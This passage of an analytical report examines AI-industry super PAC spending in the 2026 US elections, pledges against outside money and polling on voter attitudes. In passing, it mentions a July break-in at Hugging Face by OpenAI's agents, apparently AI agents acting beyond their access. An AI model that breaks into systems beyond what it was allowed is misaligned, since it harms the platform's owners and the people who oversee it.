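Comparing one race with three can't show how much of this the pledge caused, and Common Cause wanted other candidates to adopt it. The Massachusetts candidates were also unusually good at raising money. Spending reached $77 million, the most for any Senate race at the time, which would have made the outside share smaller even without an agreement. But outside groups also spent far fewer dollars, about $8 million in Massachusetts compared with an average of $45 million in the other states. They had been spending millions there until the candidates signed, and then stopped almost all advertising, so the pledge very probably made a large difference in this race.

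An agreement like Brown and Warren's may not work as well against AI money. Brown and Warren didn't know which of them outside groups would help more. Leading the Future often removes that uncertainty by announcing whom it supports, and a candidate who knows the advertising will favor her has little reason to give it up. Opponents would be more likely to agree before any AI group had entered the race.

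### Lander's offer to Goldman

Brad Lander, a former New York City comptroller, tried this in March 2026 while challenging Dan Goldman, a Democratic member of the House whose district covers lower Manhattan and part of Brooklyn. No super PAC had yet spent money on the race. Lander was mostly worried about AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, but Jacobin's *Brad Lander Is Demanding an AIPAC-Free Congressional Race* (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency PACs that had backed Goldman before were also considering spending on the race.

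Lander asked Goldman to sign the 2026 version of the People's Pledge. Goldman's campaign pointed out that Lander was seeking support from the Working Families Party, which has its own super PAC, and from Indivisible, a progressive group. It then proposed a different agreement, under which both campaigns and their allies would "cease all negative messaging" and "reject outside interference in the election entirely", according to Goldiner's *Brad Lander, Dan Goldman feud over 'dark money'*. Goldman also wanted seven televised debates.

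The counter-offer was broader than Lander's offer in one respect, because it would have stopped the candidates' own attacks. That would have suited a sitting member of Congress, whose challenger has to give voters a reason to replace him. But the counter-offer had no financial penalty, so it was closer to a joint disavowal than to the People's Pledge.

Goldman and Lander never agreed on a pledge, and outside money helped both. According to The Politics Brief, New Yorkers Fighting Back spent more than $300,000 for Goldman, while Lander was one of three candidates whom American Priorities promised to help. Goldman posted a video claiming that Lander was the only candidate in the race "taking super PAC dark money", a claim the newsletter called false. Lander's spokeswoman said the pledge "was intended to be binding if both candidates pledged".

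Lander won on 23 June, according to Ballotpedia's *Brad Lander (D) defeated incumbent Daniel Goldman (D)* (2026). His win is weak evidence that voters punished Goldman for refusing, because Lander was ahead in the polls before the vote and had endorsements from Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Bernie Sanders. The race shows more clearly what the People's Pledge leaves out. Goldman, an heir to the Levi Strauss fortune, outspent Lander on the air by more than seven to one, according to JTA's *Lander trounces Goldman, vows to stand up ‘loud’ for Palestinians in Congress* (2026). The pledge would not have limited that spending or covered the $45,500 that, according to Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed, Goldman received directly from AI and cryptocurrency companies and people associated with them.

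### When the other candidate refuses

The pledge most often fails because a candidate refuses it. According to *The People's Pledge Gimmick* (Wachob, 2015), dozens of candidates had proposed one by mid-2015, but Brown and Warren were still the only general-election opponents for Congress who had both agreed. Brown turned the pledge down when he ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014, and Common Cause complained about it at the time in *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate N.H. Senate Contest*.

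Wachob, writing for a group that opposes limits on political spending, thinks candidates offer the pledge out of self-interest, when they are ahead or have more money, and that their opponents can see this. Sitaraman largely agrees about the incentives, but he argues that refusing the pledge hurts a candidate because every new outside advertisement gives journalists and the other candidate a reason to bring up the refusal again.

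Larry Cohen, a former president of the Communications Workers of America, organized a letter in which Democratic donors called on all primary candidates to take the pledge, implying that they might stop giving to those who don't. This could persuade candidates who depend on these donors, but is unlikely to persuade those who can pay for their own campaigns or expect an AI super PAC to replace the money.

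Wachob also objects to the pledge when it works. He argues that voters learn from advertising and that the candidates are silencing everyone but themselves. But the groups remain free to speak, and the penalty falls on the candidate. His objection is also weaker for AI networks than for most groups, because so many of their advertisements leave out the subject the networks care about.

### When the money comes under another name

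Denise Powell's primary in Nebraska shows how little a promise about one donor may achieve. Powell, a Democrat running for an open House seat in Omaha, said in January 2026 that she would accept no money from special interest groups, according to Jewish Insider's *Most Democratic candidates in key Nebraska swing seat say they’ll reject pro-Israel* (2026). In April, Democratic Majority for Israel, a pro-Israel group, bought advertising time to attack her main opponent, John Cavanaugh. The group withdrew the advertisements after Powell repeated publicly that she wasn't accepting money from such groups.

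The American Prospect (2026) found that by Monday, New Democrat Majority PAC had increased its own purchase by the same amount, with the same reservations on the same channels. *Democratic Majority for Israel Secretly Spending for Powell* (2026), from John Cavanaugh's campaign, put the original purchase at $176,050, of which only $659 worth had aired. But Jewish Insider put the planned spending at $750,000, the same total The American Prospect gave for New Democrat Majority's purchases. A person familiar with the pro-Israel group's thinking told Jewish Insider that the group had moved its resources to other races for "strategic reasons".

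The matching reservations are good evidence that one group took over the other's airtime, but not that Powell arranged it. She won by about two percentage points, according to Michigan Public's *Denise Powell wins Democratic primary for Nebraska's 2nd congressional district* (2026).

AI networks could easily do the same thing, since each already advertises under several names. A candidate who disavows only Leading the Future has not disavowed Think Big. The People's Pledge handles this better because its penalty depends on who benefits from an advertisement, not on who paid for it. If Powell and Cavanaugh had signed one with a 50% penalty, Powell would have owed $375,000 for New Democrat Majority's $750,000, and no one would have had to prove where the money came from. Cavanaugh would have owed $136,000 for the $272,000 that, according to The American Prospect, the Congressional Progressive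 Caucus PAC spent to help him.

This also avoids the argument over whether money from Public First counts as AI money. A serious drawback is that a candidate has to discourage unions and environmental groups as well as AI investors. A pledge could limit the penalty to AI groups, but the candidates would have to agree on which groups those are, and a new super PAC may not reveal its donors until after the vote.

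### When a hostile group exploits the penalty

A group can also drain a candidate's account by pretending to support the candidate. Sitaraman imagines an advertisement from "Businessmen Supporting Scott Brown" that thanks Brown for voting against equal pay legislation. Brown would owe the penalty because the wording is friendly, but the message would lose him votes in Massachusetts.

Wachob describes a similar case in Arizona in 2008, under a state program that gave candidates extra public money when outside groups helped their opponents. A gay rights organization sent an email "supporting" a socially conservative candidate, which angered the candidate's own supporters and brought the opponent extra funds.

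Groups were meddling in the other party's primaries again in 2026. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that favors campaign finance reform, reports that a super PAC tied to Republican operatives spent at least $3.1 million in Democratic primaries in Nebraska, Pennsylvania and Texas. It apparently wanted to help candidates who looked easier to beat in November. Under a People's Pledge, those candidates would have owed about $1.5 million because of this spending, even though it came from people who wanted their party to lose.

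In the 2012 pledge, Brown and Warren promised to deal with "sham ads" together, but the candidate who gains from a fake advertisement has little reason to cooperate. The other must then persuade journalists that it is fake or refuse to pay. Opponents could instead name a neutral person to decide whether an advertisement is fake. They could also cap the total penalty, but once a group had spent enough to reach the cap, the candidate would owe nothing more for its further advertising.

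The trick is at least expensive, because at a 50% rate a group has to spend two dollars for every dollar it takes from the candidate. The trick would make the most sense against a candidate with little money, or for a network as rich as Leading the Future.

### When the spending falls outside the terms

Brown's dispute over the oil advertisements was about wording. Federal law counts a message as an independent expenditure only if it expressly urges people to elect or defeat a candidate. The 2012 pledge also covered any broadcast advertisement that "promotes or supports" a candidate. That wording would have covered a television advertisement like the one in which Public First Action praised Josh Gottheimer without asking anyone to vote for him. A pledge that copied the federal definition might not have covered it.

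Good wording doesn't help if nobody can find out what an advertisement cost. Groups don't have to report issue advertisements to the FEC until 30 days before a primary or 60 days before a general election. Before then, campaigns have to rely on station records and press releases. Online advertising, which the AI networks have bought a lot of, is even harder to track because a group can show it to a few thousand people whom neither campaign is watching.

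Groups can also switch to methods that the pledge doesn't cover. In September 2012, Crossroads GPS started paying for recorded telephone calls about Warren. Three Democrats running for governor of Rhode Island signed a similar pledge in 2014, and the only known violation was a $1,200 newspaper advertisement, according to *Rolling Back the Tide* (Crowther, 2014). But a super PAC supporting one of them spent $75,000 on mail, which the pledge didn't cover. A public employees' union also spent $100,000 on a video that it posted on YouTube, which was outside the terms because the union didn't pay anyone to distribute it.

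Crowther still counts Rhode Island as a success, and the sums were small in a race that cost $12 million. The 2013 Senate primary in Massachusetts was less encouraging. Stephen Lynch and Edward Markey extended their pledge to cover mail from outside groups, yet the Sunlight Foundation counted nearly $1.3 million in outside spending before the race was over. Some of that spending may have been allowed, since the pledge still exempted organizations' messages to their own members. When an abortion rights group reported spending nearly $8,000 on "copy, art and production" and "list rental", the Center for Public Integrity (2013) could not tell from the filings whether the pledge covered it.

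## How Democrats responded, and what refusal costs them

Ocasio-Cortez does not appear to have turned her post into a formal pledge. There is no public text from her for politicians to sign, and no public list of signers. She has signed such a pledge against fossil fuel money. No Fossil Fuel Money's *Candidates* page lists her by name, so a reporter who found an oil executive's check in her filings could ask her about it.

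Activists and other Democrats took up the idea over the following months, usually in a narrower form.

### The Bleeding the Future pledge

The organizers of QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI's ChatGPT, came closest to creating a formal pledge. They brought together more than 50 groups, including Indivisible, the Sunrise Movement and End Citizens United, in a campaign called Bleeding the Future, and asked politicians to reject Leading the Future. The signers include Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York, and two House candidates, Angela Gonzales-Torres in California and Tom Perriello in Virginia.

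The campaign's petition, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, calls on politicians to reject all funding from Leading the Future and publicly condemn its attempts to undermine AI laws. Rejecting the funding changes little for federal candidates, since a super PAC cannot legally give them money. Candidates can also keep a promise to condemn the group while its advertisements continue.

The petition's title is also much broader than the pledge. A signer could keep to the pledge's wording and still accept $7,000 from Greg Brockman and $10,000 from Google's PAC, and welcome any amount of advertising from Public First's super PACs. Markey went further in his own statement, also rejecting money from "the MAGA tech oligarchs who fund it."

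The organizers say they chose Leading the Future because it is the largest AI super PAC and has the worst agenda. This probably made the pledge easier to sign for Democrats with friends among AI safety researchers. Perriello praised the "true architects of AI" for begging legislators to take its risks seriously, and criticized only "some C Suites" for trying to drown them out.

### The April resolution and the letter to five House Democrats

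On 9 April, two weeks after Ocasio-Cortez's post, the resolutions committee of the Democratic National Committee (DNC) met in New Orleans and approved a measure "condemning the influence of dark money in the 2026 Democratic primary elections". According to Jewish Insider's *DNC resolution criticizing AIPAC involvement in primaries voted down in committee*, the measure criticized the AI and cryptocurrency industries. Doshi (2026), in *DNC votes down 'dark money' resolution singling out AIPAC*, reports that it named no specific groups. Both accounts can be true, because a resolution can criticize an industry without naming a group such as Leading the Future.

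The committee then rejected a separate resolution about the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. DNC chair Ken Martin explained that "instead of going one-by-one, we passed a blanket repudiation".

The resolution had no legal force, so it couldn't limit anyone's spending, and it set no penalty for a candidate who welcomed the industry's help. Its subject also didn't fit most AI money, which went through super PACs that name their donors. A Democrat could have agreed with all of it and still welcomed Think Big's advertisements.

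On 15 April, the day new FEC filings came out, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 13 other organizations wrote to five House Democrats endorsed by Leading the Future, asking them to disavow the network and reject its endorsement. The five were Yvette Clarke of New York, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The groups included Common Cause, Friends of the Earth and several parents' organizations. Sacha Haworth, who runs The Tech Oversight Project, said members of Congress had to decide whether they were on the side of "Big Tech or the people they serve".

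The groups made a largely partisan argument. They called Leading the Future's funders "Donald Trump's biggest backers" and warned that pre-emption would concentrate power over AI in his hands. The argument was an effective way to embarrass Democrats, but it left out donors such as Ron Conway, who has given millions of dollars to Democratic groups. It also gave the five no reason to turn down Public First's advertisements, one of which had already praised Gottheimer.

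Liccardo seems to be the only one of the five who answered publicly. The Information's *How One Silicon Valley Congressman is Trying Get AI Mega Money Out* reports that his staff learned of the endorsement from a reporter's call in early April, and that he refuses the network's funding to avoid looking captured by the industry. Hoodline's *San Jose Rep Caught In Crossfire Over AI Super PAC Cash* (2026) says the groups behind the letter acknowledged that he had taken no money from Leading the Future. They wanted him to break with it publicly, and local activists were still asking for that in mid-April.

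Liccardo's spokesperson said a sensible federal framework should be a precondition for pre-emption. Liccardo was considering a bill to create an appointed, bipartisan body that would set national safety standards. Companies that met the standards might be exempt from state rules. That differs considerably from the outcome feared in the letter. Brad Carson of Public First Action has said he could accept pre-emption on similar terms. Ro Khanna, a progressive who represents a nearby district, defended Liccardo as principled and thoughtful.

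### Ocasio-Cortez's caucus and Casar's campaign

On 27 May, Ocasio-Cortez launched the End Corruption Caucus with fellow House Democrats Jason Crow of Colorado and Mike Levin of California. She said its aims were to remove "dark money and special interests" from government, stop officials from moving into lobbying jobs, and enforce accountability. The three also introduced a resolution asking Congress to denounce corruption. Their announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez, Crow, Levin Launch End Corruption Caucus* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), is mostly about President Trump's personal enrichment. It doesn't mention AI money or commit caucus members to refusing donations from any industry.

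Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, did more to sustain the demand. In August he urged Democrats to reject help from Leading the Future and predicted that the network would soon be "as toxic as AIPAC is today". In an interview that Common Dreams reported, he acknowledged that Democrats who sided with the large majority in favor of AI regulation might lose some donations, but argued that they should gain public support.

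On 30 September, Casar said he had evidence that "the pressure is working". Greg Brockman had just told OpenAI staff in an internal message that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. He and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* (Johnson, 2026).

Brockman's message is good evidence that the network's reputation had become a problem for one of its largest donors, but much weaker evidence that refusals by Democrats had any effect. Brockman was responding to people at OpenAI, and he didn't mention any candidate who had turned down the network's support. Critics like Casar may have helped turn OpenAI's staff against the donations, but so could the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The decision also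 came too late to matter much in 2026, because the network kept what the Brockmans had already given.

Casar's focus on donors was more promising than the approach of most pledges, though, because a candidate can't stop a super PAC from spending but a donor can stop funding it.

### The AI Pact is about policy

More than 15 candidates signed a different document, the AI Pact, which consists of five promises about regulating AI and data centers. It is not a pledge about money, although it came from the Political Integrity Project, which grades candidates on their anti-corruption commitments. Signers agree, for example, to advocate mandatory safety reviews of AI models, support payments to workers from AI's profits, and let consumers and companies sue over harm that a model causes. They also promise to support bans on tax breaks and excessive energy use for data centers, though the pact does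 not commit them to a moratorium.

Early signers included Justin Pearson, who had answered Ocasio-Cortez's post with "Yes!!!!!!!!", and Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas. Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska, was the only early signer who was not a Democrat.

A signer can keep all five of the pact's promises while taking the legal maximum from every AI executive, and refusing all AI money doesn't stop a candidate from opposing all five. Voters who mainly want to know how a candidate will vote on AI learn more from the pact than from a donation pledge, because the pact names policies. But it doesn't address Ocasio-Cortez's worry that legislators who make such promises may later weaken them to please donors.

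### Why some Democrats accepted the support

When Leading the Future endorsed Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, Josh Vlasto told Axios' *Scoop* that the network wanted a broad coalition of federal and state policymakers who believed in "putting the politics and extremes aside". All three Democrats had said that AI needs regulation, for reasons including privacy, jobs and the environment. They didn't have to oppose regulation to get the endorsement, but Hoyle's shifting statements show that it could still be embarrassing.

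The coalition argument has some merit, because a national AI law will need Democratic votes in the Senate. If all Democrats refuse to deal with the industry, its donors will have little reason to support anyone but Republicans, and Democrats may have less influence over the law. But a legislator can negotiate with companies without benefiting from their advertising, so the argument justifies meeting Vlasto but not letting his network pay for a campaign.

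Some Democrats agreed with the network before it spent anything on them. Torres had introduced a bill in 2025 to encourage AI innovation, which critics considered too friendly to the industry. Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman trying to return to the House from Illinois, said he wanted his economically marginalized district to be part of the AI revolution from the start. Leading the Future spent $1.4 million supporting him, Common Dreams reports. A politician who thinks AI will bring jobs to poor neighborhoods has no obvious reason to reject help from people who agree. Several labor unions also support data center construction because it creates jobs.

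Gottheimer is harder to classify, because both AI networks supported him. He may hold views that both find acceptable, or both may want a good relationship with a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI. He does not seem to have explained publicly why he kept Leading the Future's endorsement. In September, *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) reported that members of the commission had received outsized support, apparently intended to shape the party's policy. That suspicion about the donors' motives is reasonable, but only a changed position, or a weaker proposal than the members had wanted, would show that the donors succeeded.

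Other Democrats want to change the rules but follow the existing ones in the meantime. Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat who refuses corporate PAC money, leads the Abolish Super PACs Act. Its cosponsors include Grace Meng of New York, Mike Thompson of California and Valerie Foushee, who all accept corporate PAC money. Their positions can be consistent, since a legislator can think that a source of money should be illegal for everyone and also that giving it up alone would only help her opponents.

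Democrats also disagree about which money is worse. In a 2026 House runoff in Houston, Al Green criticized Christian Menefee because a cryptocurrency super PAC had spent more than $4 million to help him, The Texas Tribune reports. Menefee criticized Green for taking contributions from corporate PACs. Green could have returned those contributions, but Menefee could not return the super PAC's much larger spending because the money never went to him.

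### The hours and the dues

In August, NOTUS reporters González and Goba interviewed House Democrats about the burden of refusing corporate PAC money. *The struggle of being a no-corporate-PAC-money Democrat* reports that the burden is mainly time. Members or their campaign teams typically spend 10 to 20 hours a week on "call time", telephoning individuals to ask for donations.

| Democrat | Time spent raising money |
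|---|---|
| Dave Min, California | 20 hours a week |
| An unnamed member, as a first-time candidate | About 40 hours a week |
| The same member's campaign now | 10 to 15 hours a week |
| Pramila Jayapal, Washington | About two hours a month on calls |

The hours spent fundraising leave less time for other work. One unnamed Democrat decides whether to attend a committee hearing or other meeting partly based on whether there are donors to see. Delia Ramirez of Illinois said that she sometimes holds fewer community events and sees less of her family. A legislator who refuses corporate money to avoid favoring donors may end up spending half a working week talking to donors. Most of these donors have no business before Congress, but people who can give thousands of dollars are still much richer than the average voter.

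The interviews don't show how many of those hours result from refusing corporate PAC money. Members who accept it also call donors, but the reporters give no figures for them. A fair comparison would need members in similar districts who differ mainly in whether they take the money.

House Democrats also owe dues to the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which spends the money on close races. An unnamed member told NOTUS that the committee constantly asks for full dues, which are "really hard to pay" without corporate money. When a Democrat in a safe seat refuses corporate checks, the committee may therefore have less to spend on colleagues in competitive districts.

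Emily Randall of Washington State took no corporate PAC money during six years in the state legislature or in her first campaign for Congress, when she often had to make calls instead of knocking on doors. She began accepting it immediately after she won in 2024 because, she said, her job as a member with a safe seat was to raise as much as possible for Democrats in difficult races.

Randall's explanation is plausible, but also convenient for the companies. If an AI company's PAC gives her $5,000 and she passes an equal sum to the party, the company has helped House Democrats as a group and made contact with a legislator who will probably be in office for years.

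Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, by contrast, stopped accepting corporate PAC money in 2018, after he had become the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee. He raised more than $1.1 million in the 2018 election cycle, the last in which he took such money, and more than $750,000 between January 2025 and June 2026.

The second figure covers only 18 months, so the drop is smaller than it looks. If the first covers the full two years, his average fell from about $46,000 a month to about $42,000. Inflation makes the real decline bigger, but including the missing months before the election, when donors tend to give more, would probably make it smaller. McGovern's experience suggests that an established member can give up corporate PAC money without a collapse in fundraising.

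### The cost of refusing only AI money

These costs come from refusing corporate PAC money from every industry. Refusing it only from AI companies would cost much less. If the PACs of four large technology companies each gave a candidate the maximum for a primary and a general election, the candidate would receive $40,000 in total, about a twentieth of what McGovern raised in those 18 months.

A promise to refuse gifts from AI companies' employees would cost more, and most of the loss would fall on candidates who favor strict rules. A Democrat unknown to AI researchers would lose nothing, but Alex Bores and Scott Wiener would each have lost more than $100,000 from Anthropic's staff alone.

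The largest risk of opposing the industry is a well-funded primary challenger, and politicians face it whether or not they accept the industry's donations. Ramirez told NOTUS that AIPAC, AI and cryptocurrency groups would like to be rid of someone like her. If she doesn't have enough money in the bank, she expects them to fund a primary challenger, and "it's really hard to beat $30 million". Bores's race shows that her fear is reasonable. An AI super PAC can therefore make its opponents spend more time with donors without buying any advertisements.

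### Who can afford to refuse

Refusal is easiest for politicians with a national following. Ocasio-Cortez raised $23 million from individuals in 2025, so the most that four technology PACs could give her in two years is less than she raised from individuals in an average day. Jayapal gets most of her money through texts and emails. McGovern credits social media and C-SPAN, which broadcasts his House speeches, and he admits that refusing is harder for a new member who is little known outside the district.

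A rich district also makes refusal easier. Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, said he has access to many more wealthy donors than his colleagues do, so he doesn't consider himself "morally superior" to them. He favors public financing of campaigns. Ocasio-Cortez told NOTUS that candidates who are women, people of color or from poorer backgrounds often don't have a personal network of people with thousands of dollars to give. Lee answers that corporate money makes this worse, since those candidates then have to compete with opponents who have it.

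Refusal can also cost challengers little, because corporate PACs often wouldn't have given them money anyway. These PACs give mostly to incumbents, because they want relationships with people who vote on laws and because incumbents usually win. The promise is better tested once a challenger wins and the PACs start offering money.

The Intercept (2026) found that Jasmine Crockett's first campaign for the Texas legislature, for example, began accepting corporate PAC money once she had won the Democratic primary, although she had no opponent in the general election. The campaign took $11,500 from corporate PACs and companies, including the PACs of AT&T and Comcast. Randall waited until she had won the general election. A long list of first-time candidates who refuse corporate money is therefore weaker evidence of a change in the party than a shorter list of committee chairs who refuse it would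 be.

### Whether Democrats would disarm alone

The usual objection to such pledges is that Democrats would be giving up a weapon that their opponents keep. It came up again on 23 November, when the DNC announced a rule for its 2028 presidential primary. To take part in the party's debates, a candidate must sign a pledge to denounce advertising by super PACs and dark-money nonprofits. The rule covers every industry, so it would apply to both AI networks. Moore (2026), in *DNC Ties 2028 Debate Stage to a Pledge Against Dark Money*, explains how it works:

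1. A campaign reports an advertisement to the DNC, which decides whether the pledge covers it.
2. If the advertisement promotes a candidate, that candidate must denounce the spending. If it attacks a candidate, all of that candidate's Democratic rivals must denounce it.
3. The DNC posts the complaints and denunciations on a public tracker.
4. A candidate who misses the deadline can't take part in debates until they comply.

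Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, was among the Democrats who questioned whether candidates could safely denounce super PACs that remain free to attack them, according to a conservative blog post by Chastain (2026), *Democrats Worried DNC's Super PAC Pledge Could Leave Candidates Defenseless*. Rob Flaherty, a deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, raised the same concern. He added that the rule could help self-funded candidates and that the nominee might have to take back a denunciation in the general election, according to Greenwood (2026), *What the DNC's 'Fair Campaign Practices' Pledge Means for Super PACs*.

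The objectors have some precedent on their side. Barack Obama's team dropped its opposition to super PACs in the 2012 campaign and openly promoted one that backed him. Otterbein (2026) recalls in *DNC limits 2028 primary candidates' ties to big-money groups* that Joe Biden's campaign publicly ended its own opposition during the 2020 primary, and that a super PAC supporting him started soon afterwards. Both men decided they needed the help once the race became difficult.

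Defenders of the DNC's rule can answer that it doesn't weaken Democrats against Republicans, because it doesn't apply in the general election or to groups that attack Republicans without backing a particular Democrat. In the primary, every Democrat who wants to debate has to make the same promise, so nobody gives up an advantage that a rival on the stage keeps. This is the main benefit of a party rule over the individual pledges that Ocasio-Cortez asked for, since a candidate who signs a pledge alone helps any opponent who doesn't.

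Refusing AI money in 2026 carried less risk of losing seats to Republicans than the objection implies. The two networks concentrated on primaries, where a Democrat who rejected their help risked losing to another Democrat. But if the whole party turned against the industry, Leading the Future might try to defeat Democrats in general elections, as Fairshake did with Sherrod Brown, and a promise to refuse money couldn't protect them from that.

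Some supporters also deny that refusing is a net loss. In the DNC's collection of endorsements, *WTAS* (2026), Elizabeth Warren said the midterms had proved that "the many beat the money". According to González and Goba, the progressive think tank Data for Progress found that Democrats who take corporate PAC money do significantly worse against a Republican than those who reject it. If voters reward refusal that much, a candidate might benefit overall even with fewer advertisements.

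The rule may not deprive any candidate of outside support. Groups can keep advertising after a candidate denounces them, and the candidate has to denounce each group only once. *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money* (Schneid, 2026) reports that experts had questions about enforcement and effectiveness. The pledge doesn't cover canvassing, text messages or automated calls, or any spending by trade associations, unions or corporations themselves. An operative who has worked for presidential super PACs told Greenwood that such groups would have to "get a bit more creative". The operative cited Ron DeSantis's 2024 campaign, in which a super PAC ran canvassing in Iowa and held events with DeSantis as a "special guest".

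The rule also leaves out House and Senate primaries. If it had applied in Manhattan, Micah Lasher and Jack Schlossberg would have had to denounce Leading the Future's attacks on Bores, and Bores would have had to denounce the super PACs helping him. Bernie Sanders praised the rule and asked the party to extend it to Congress.

The DNC's plan doesn't address Flaherty's point about rich candidates. When the party began work on the rule in August 2025, it said a comprehensive solution would have to come from Congress and include a constitutional amendment to overturn decisions like *Citizens United*. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states, so current law will almost certainly still apply when Democrats make decisions about AI money in 2028.

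## Whether voters distrust candidates backed by AI money

Ocasio-Cortez predicted that Democrats who took AI industry money would lose authority and trust. Most 2026 polls on AI seem to support her prediction.

Much of that polling, however, bears on her prediction only indirectly. Voters can dislike AI without caring who pays for a candidate's advertisements. They can also object to the money but still vote for the candidate it helps because the other candidate seems worse. Voters who never hear about the money can't hold it against the candidate.

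### What Americans think of AI

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a CNN poll from September in which more than 75% had fears and concerns about AI's growth. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March, the month of Ocasio-Cortez's post, that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In July, the Marquette Law School Poll found that people still opposed data centers and thought AI would be bad for society. None of these pollsters campaigns for or against the industry.

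The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports similar opinions in places where control of Congress was in doubt. The institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, surveyed 2,830 likely voters online in ten toss-up House districts from 17 to 21 January and 3,969 in eight states from 2 to 8 February. In each survey, 81% preferred regulatory guardrails on AI, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states wanted no regulation. People can easily agree with "guardrails" because the word doesn't specify how strict the rules would be or what drawbacks they might have. But in a comparison that didn't depend on that word, 55% in the states were more concerned about AI's risks and only 19% were more excited about its growth.

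Voters have less settled opinions about the grander claims for AI. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, showed voters a statement by Marc Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's main donors. He had written that AI is quite possibly the best thing our civilization has ever created and that developing it is a moral obligation. 32% of the voters agreed, 31% disagreed, and more than a third did neither. Those who did neither may not react strongly on learning that an AI investor supports their representative.

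Leading the Future's main goal, pre-empting state AI rules, is less popular than Andreessen's optimism. The same institute sponsored a YouGov survey on the issue in November 2025. According to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, 57% of voters opposed blocking state AI rules through a military spending bill, and 19% supported it. Trump voters also opposed it, by 43% to 25%. Some respondents may have objected to putting AI policy in a defense bill rather than to pre-emption itself. Public Citizen campaigns against the industry's influence, and its collection includes few results favorable to AI companies.

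Voters can also dislike AI without basing their vote on it. Lesniewski (2026), in *At the Races*, reported in mid-September that fears about unregulated AI showed no sign of overtaking the economy as voters' top issue. The two issues overlap, since a voter who blames a data center for her electricity bill would probably call that an economic concern. Still, a candidate whom voters trust on prices could win even if those voters are quite uneasy about AI.

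### What they think of AI money

The best independent evidence on how voters view AI money comes from a poll for Politico by Public First, an independent polling firm not to be confused with Public First Action. The poll surveyed 2,035 adults online from 11 to 14 April 2026, according to Guavy's *Public Skepticism of AI and Crypto May Pose Challenge for Tech-Backed Candidates*.

The pollsters asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates backed by different groups. Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reports that people were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI regulation than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and technology companies. This looks bad for Leading the Future, but both candidates had an interest group behind them, so the comparison mostly measures which cause people prefer.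 It doesn't show whether a candidate would do better without interest-group support.

The result may even be encouraging for Democrats backed by Public First Action, since its super PACs also want stricter rules. But Politico describes the backers by their aims, not their funders. People might have been less enthusiastic about the group that wants stricter rules if they had known that an AI company's chief executive gave it $1 million. Ocasio-Cortez's argument applies to both kinds of AI money, but this poll supports it for only one.

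Many Americans dislike political money in general, and this also counts against AI money. In the April poll, 41% said special interest groups have too much influence on politics, 23% said they have the right amount and 12% too little. Politico's *Republicans and Democrats agree on 1 big election issue* (2026) reports that 72% of Americans think there is too much money in politics and 5% disagree. Majorities in both parties considered special interest spending a type of corruption. Such views could hurt a candidate with AI backing, but they could also protect her, because a voter who assumes every politician depends on some interest group has little reason to single out the one who depends on AI investors.

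### The October poll in three states

The strongest result against AI money comes from Guardrails Action, an advocacy group within Guardrails Alliance. It surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, which all have close Senate races. Three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who turned out to have accepted a donation from an AI super PAC (Landymore, 2026, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*). One in four said they would cross party lines for a candidate who firmly opposed AI companies and data center construction.

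Charles Blaettler, the political director of Guardrails Alliance, said that AI super PACs were "more toxic with voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC". Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported the comparison with AIPAC on 8 October. Two months earlier, Greg Casar had predicted that Leading the Future would become as toxic as AIPAC.

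The sponsor, Guardrails Alliance, had an obvious interest in this result because it raises money to oppose candidates with AI backing. One day earlier, Curi (2026) had reported on its new campaign against them in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. The group therefore had reasons to choose questions that would produce large numbers and to publicize the largest, though this doesn't make the numbers false.

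The question, as Landymore paraphrases it, also describes a donation that would be illegal in a race for Congress. "Accepted a donation" suggests that the candidate made a choice, and voters may judge that more harshly than an advertisement a group ran without asking the candidate. This makes the result hard to apply to candidates like Val Hoyle, whose campaign received no money from Leading the Future. It applies somewhat better to candidates who accept checks from AI executives, although those checks are far smaller than the term "super PAC" implies.

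"Less likely" is also a weak measure of lost votes. A Republican who would never vote for a Democrat can say that AI money makes him less likely to do so, but the Democrat loses no vote. For others, the answer may reflect a slight doubt that they forget by election day. To estimate how many votes the three-quarters represent, a pollster would have to know whom these people would otherwise have supported and how many would change their minds.

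AIPAC is also an awkward comparison because it is a single organization with supporters as well as opponents. The Jerusalem Post describes a poll in which 40% of Jewish Democrats said AIPAC's backing would make them less likely to support a candidate, 13% said more likely and 47% said it would make no difference. Few voters have any loyalty to AI super PACs as a category. The category could therefore poll worse than AIPAC even if AIPAC's backing changed more votes, because people with strong feelings about Israel are more likely to act on them.

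### The claims about corporate PAC money

Two other organizations have said that Democrats do better when they refuse all corporate PAC money, though both claims are weaker than they sound. If the organizations are right, a promise to refuse AI money might bring a similar advantage.

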